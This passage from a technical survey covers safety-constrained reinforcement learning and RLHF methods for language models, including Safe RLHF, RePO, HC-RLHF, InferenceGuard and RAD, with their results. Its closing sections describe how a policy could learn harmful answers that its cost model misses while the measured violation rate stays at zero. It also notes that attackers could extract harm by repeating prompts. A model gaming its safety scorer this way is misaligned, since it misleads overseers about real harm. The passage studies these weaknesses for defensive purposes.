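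This diagnosis fits policies that slightly exceed their limit while earning a high reward, but not the PointGoal1 runs that earned no reward and still exceeded the limit fivefold.

Wagner and colleagues offer a better explanation for the lost reward. When CPO cannot find an update within the limit, it ignores reward and only reduces cost. If the policy rarely gets within the limit, CPO may spend most of training doing this. It may also learn to avoid a whole region because of one bad action there, instead of unlearning that action. SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. On PointGoal2, SB-TRPO earned a reward of 2.4 with a mean cost of 18, while CPO earned −1.5 with a lower mean cost of 9.3. Wagner and colleagues still recommend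 adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

Results with a safety filter suggest that an agent can do some benchmark tasks safely without losing return. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that checks the agent's proposed actions and overrides unsafe ones. On Safety-Gymnasium's Goal and Circle tasks, an agent whose filter checked actions by simulating their consequences had no violations, and its return matched or exceeded those of CPO and unconstrained SAC. With a learned filter, which sometimes made mistakes, violations were much rarer than without a filter but still occurred. Eliminating violations therefore depended on an accurate simulator, which methods that learn only from costs do not have.

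## Probability limits in training language models

Training a language model involves the same choice between limiting the average cost and limiting how often the cost is too high. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting version.

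The language model is the policy, and its actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer. An episode is one answer $y$ to one prompt $x$. Its cost $C(x,y)$ is a harmfulness score from another network, the cost model. A violation is an answer whose score exceeds the limit $d$, usually zero. The cost is random because users send different prompts and the language model samples its answers.

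### Safe RLHF and the offsetting of harmful answers

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, first wrote down the strictest version of the problem, which maximises reward subject to $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average over prompts and answers instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d .$$

A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. To train the cost model, crowdworkers marked which of two answers was more harmful and whether each was harmful. The harmful-or-harmless labels train the model to score harmful answers above zero and harmless answers below it.

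The team trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. From the second round on, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. On the team's evaluation prompts, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, but the constraint does not guarantee this improvement.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the weakness "safety compensation". If a harmless answer scores −10 and a harmful one scores +5, the average is −2.5, so the constraint holds although half of the answers are harmful. Now suppose 60% of answers score −5 and 40% score +5, for an average of −1. If training makes the harmless answers even more cautious, so that they score −10, the average falls to −4 and the multiplier falls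 too, although 40% of answers are still harmful.

When costs are never negative, Markov's inequality at least bounds how often very large overruns occur. This bound does not hold when scores can be negative, even with a stricter $d$. With $d = -10$, for example, half of the answers can score +5 if the other half score −25.

Peng and colleagues also observed the problem in training. They started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer.

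The exact remedy from earlier, a cost of 1 for each violation and a budget of $\varepsilon$, is simple to apply here because each episode has a single cost at the end, so the policy needs no running total. As before, the drawback is that a score just above zero counts as much as a very high one.

### Penalising each harmful answer

Rectified policy optimisation (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, returns to the requirement that every answer score at most zero. This is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[(C)^+] = 0$, where $(C)^+$ is the score if positive and zero otherwise, so harmless answers can no longer offset harmful ones. Each round has three steps:

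1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. A PPO update raises reward on the safe answers. On the unsafe ones it raises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, divided by $1 + \lambda$.
3. The penalty $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the batch average of $(C)^+$, up to a fixed maximum.

A language model gives every sequence of tokens positive probability, so it cannot meet the requirement exactly if any harmful answer exists. The penalty never falls, and as $\lambda$ approaches its maximum, RePO becomes a fixed penalty on the average excess, which does not guarantee any particular violation rate.

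The experiments used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the data set created in the Safe RLHF work. The table also includes SACPO, which trains directly on preference data for safety and helpfulness in turn. GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
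| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

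RePO had the highest share of safe answers by both measures. It also had the lowest average cost, so some of its advantage may come from lowering costs overall. Safe RLHF with a stricter average limit would have been a useful control, especially on Llama, where the average costs differ most.

### Training on the worst answers

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) maximise the CVaR of the reward, which is its average over the worst share $\varepsilon$ of answers. They use no cost model and set no limit. Training starts from a model already tuned on positive or non-toxic text. At first they use every answer in the batch, so that the model also learns from good ones, and then they gradually narrow the batch to the answers with the lowest rewards.

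The tasks were to continue film reviews positively and to continue toxic comments without toxicity, with GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In the paper's plotted GPT-2 results, the risk-averse method's advantage over ordinary RLHF was largest on the most negative prompts. However, a better sentiment score doesn't ensure that a continuation fits its prompt. In one sample, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved", which raises the score from −2.99 to +0.69 but contradicts the review.

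The worst answers in a batch come mostly from the most difficult prompts. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead average the rewards of the worst share of answers to each prompt, then average over prompts. The two objectives can change very differently after the same improvement. Suppose 5% of prompts are dangerous, the model answers half of these harmfully for a reward of −10, and every other answer gets a reward of 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the CVaR over all answers is −4.5, and the average of the CVaRs for each prompt is 0.45. If the model halves its rate of harmful answers to dangerous prompts, the CVaR over all answers improves to −1.75. The average of the CVaRs for each prompt stays at 0.45, because the worst 5% of answers to each dangerous prompt are still all harmful.

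Liu, Wu and colleagues mainly aim to let the operator choose $\varepsilon$ after training. During training, the algorithm draws a value of $\varepsilon$ for each prompt, samples several answers, and updates both the policy and a second network, which uses the prompt and $\varepsilon$ to predict the tail threshold $\nu$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. A small additional network adjusts some of the model's weights according to $\varepsilon$, which proved more reliable than stating the risk level in the prompt. In tests on models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, they report that a single model trained this way performed about as well as separate models trained for single risk levels. The operator can choose how cautious the model is, but neither this method nor the one by Chaudhary and colleagues keeps violations below a stated rate.

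### High confidence in an average

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, by Chittepu and co-authors, adds a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF. Its guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[C] \le d\big) \ge 1 - \zeta ,$$

where the outer probability is over the data. The method, HC-RLHF, trains its candidate under a stricter limit, the estimated mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and then applies a *t*-test to the mean score on held-out prompts. (The printed algorithm compares the upper confidence limit with zero, which is right only for $d = 0$.)

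The confidence applies to the mean score, so harmless answers can still offset harmful ones. In the example where 60% of answers score −5 and 40% score +5, a test on 4,000 prompts would put the upper limit on the mean at about −0.9 with 90% confidence. The model would pass although 40% of its answers are harmful, and more data would make it more certain to pass. The Seldonian framework could handle violations directly if the designer tested the share of answers that score above zero instead of the mean score.

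In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and $\zeta = 0.1$, the method never returned a model whose mean cost exceeded the limit. This only just supports the guarantee, because 30 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above 9.5% with 95% confidence. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama 3.2 3B less harmful than the Safe RLHF version in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

### Tracking the budget while the model writes

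*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that controls how a language model generates text without changing its weights. InferenceGuard applies the idea of Sauté RL to text, updating the remaining safety budget after every token.

The model writes in blocks, sampling several continuations at each stage, and the method keeps those with the best scores. It gives a large penalty to finished answers that have used up their budget and to unfinished answers that a small critic predicts will do so. The critic uses the model's internal state, so the method does not need to score every partial answer with the full cost model.

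As in Sauté RL, the theorem guarantees that the policy stays within budget with probability 1 only if the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite. It also assumes that costs are never negative, so a designer who used the cost model from Safe RLHF would have to cut off its negative scores. The program can fall short of this guarantee because it uses a finite penalty, a fallible critic and a limited number of samples. With a budget of 10, it kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's answers within budget, and 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF.

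### Limits relative to a reference model

Limits on expected cost remain common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes them as the standard constrained form of RLHF. Two other papers from 2026 constrain the distribution of costs, but both compare it with the distribution from an earlier version of the model.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the quantiles of the new policy's cost with those of the reference policy. Their method, RAD, requires

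$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(q_u(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - q_u(\pi)\big)^+ du \;\ge\; \kappa ,$$

where $q_u$ is the $u$-quantile and $w$ sets how much each quantile counts. If all the weight is on the quantile at $1-\varepsilon$, this becomes $q_{1-\varepsilon}(\pi) \le q_{1-\varepsilon}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa$, the quantile constraint of QCPO with a budget that depends on the reference. Weight spread evenly over the worst share $\varepsilon$ corresponds to CVaR, and rising weights give other *spectral risk measures*, which are weighted averages of quantiles.

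The constraint counts improvements but not deteriorations. With equal weights and $\kappa = 10$, a policy could lower the first 90% of cost quantiles by 20 and raise the top 10% by 50. The integral would be 18, so the policy would pass even though its worst answers had become much worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that risk is guaranteed to fall only if such deteriorations vanish, and say they typically approach zero as training converges.

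The algorithm estimates the quantiles from sampled answers and gives an answer a bonus for each quantile that its cost does not exceed. The gradient printed in the paper omits the density of the cost at each quantile, as TQPO does. With several quantiles, this omission changes the gradient's direction as well as its length and gives too little weight to the tail, where densities are low.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, $\kappa = 10$ and three seeds. GPT-4o-mini, an outside model, compared answers to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, which was not used in training.

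| Weighting | Answers scored safe by the cost model | Judged less harmful than Safe RLHF | Judged more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The equal and single-quantile versions of RAD scored below Safe RLHF's 93% on the cost model, although the paper says that RAD models were consistently safer. The single-quantile version's results varied by 10 percentage points between seeds. The exponential version has the clearest advantage, with more safe answers and a favourable result on HarmBench.

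Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, study a different problem, in which fine-tuning on a new task undoes earlier safety training. They use supervised learning instead of RLHF. Each "episode" is one of 5,000 stored pairs of a prompt and a safe answer, and its cost $\Delta_i$ is how far the safe answer's log-probability has fallen since before fine-tuning. The chance constraint allows $\Delta_i$ to exceed 0.1, a drop of about 10% in the answer's probability, on at most 5% of examples.

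To make the constraint differentiable, they replace the violation indicator with an upper bound, $\max(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - 0.1),\, 0)$. With $\beta = 10$, this equals $10\max(\Delta_i, 0)$, so they require the average of $\max(\Delta_i, 0)$ to be at most 0.005. This limits the probability of a violation by Markov's inequality, applied to the positive part of the cost. Although they argue against average limits, the constraint in their main experiments is a very strict average limit in which negative costs cannot offset positive ones.

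At each step, the algorithm uses a linear approximation of the condition. It takes the ordinary fine-tuning update if that satisfies the approximate condition, and otherwise the closest update that does. In the hardest test, half of the fine-tuning data was harmful answers. The table shows the share of 700 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, according to a classifier, when the new task was judging the sentiment of film reviews.

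| Model | Original | After safety training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept harm at its level before fine-tuning, as designed. But for two of the three models, the "safety training" had increased harm, and the relative limit preserved that higher level. The loss in performance depended on the task. The 4B model lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on film reviews, but on school mathematics it reached only 26.7%, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

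### Low scores and actual harm

It is easy to satisfy a cost model completely. An operator could score every finished answer and replace any that scores above zero with a fixed refusal. If the refusal itself scores below zero, the violation rate is zero, with no special training. How much a limit on the scores is worth therefore depends on how well they measure harm:

$$\Pr(\text{harmful}) \;\le\; \Pr(C > d) + \Pr(\text{harmful and } C \le d).$$

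A chance constraint limits the first term on the right. The second is the share of harmful answers that the cost model misses, and none of these methods limits it.

In Safe RLHF, the cost models classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are harmful and the cost model detects 43 of them. Replacing those 43 with refusals lowers the measured violation rate to zero, but 7% of the answers are still harmful. Training can leave more harmful answers than this filtering does, because it rewards helpful answers that the cost model classifies as safe. If the policy learns to answer all 50 dangerous requests in harmful ways that the cost model misses, half of its answers are harmful and the measured rate is still zero.

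Methods that use the size of the score, such as CVaR, depend on a less accurate part of the cost model. The Safe RLHF cost models correctly identified the more harmful of two answers only 70% to 76% of the time. Some of these errors reflect disagreement among people, since the crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time.

HC-RLHF and RAD train the cost model only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these comparisons, so the data do not determine which score separates harmful from harmless answers. A high-confidence claim that the mean score is below zero therefore has no clear meaning in terms of harm. RAD's relative limit is unaffected if all scores shift by the same amount, but not if the shift differs between prompts. Safe RLHF avoids this problem by using safety labels.

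Even with a perfect cost model, the violation rate depends on which prompts are used. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful answer and the others never do. The violation rate is 0.01%, which would pass almost any test, but a user who discovers that prompt can send it 1,000 times and receive 1,000 harmful answers. Repetition also helps an attacker who has found no special prompt. If each answer to a dangerous request is harmful with probability 2.45%, independently of the others, 100 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

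The researchers have partial replies. Dai and colleagues collected new adversarial prompts and human labels between rounds, which corrects some of the cost model's errors on the current policy's answers. They also recommend additional checks before and after the model answers. Their figure of 2.45% comes from human labels, so it does not depend on the cost model, but it applies only to their evaluation prompts and to single answers, not conversations. Peng and colleagues argue that GPT-4's agreement shows that RePO did not merely overfit the cost model. GPT-4 also rated RePO safest, but on Alpaca-7B it rated SACPO safer than Safe RLHF, the reverse of the cost model's ranking. The HarmBench results for RAD are better evidence about unfamiliar prompts, though the judge is also a language model.

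The papers with formal guarantees claim less about deliberate attacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* assumes that users send the same mix of prompts after release as in testing, and warns that rephrased or adversarial prompts can weaken the guarantee. Ji and colleagues leave open whether their theorem holds against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.
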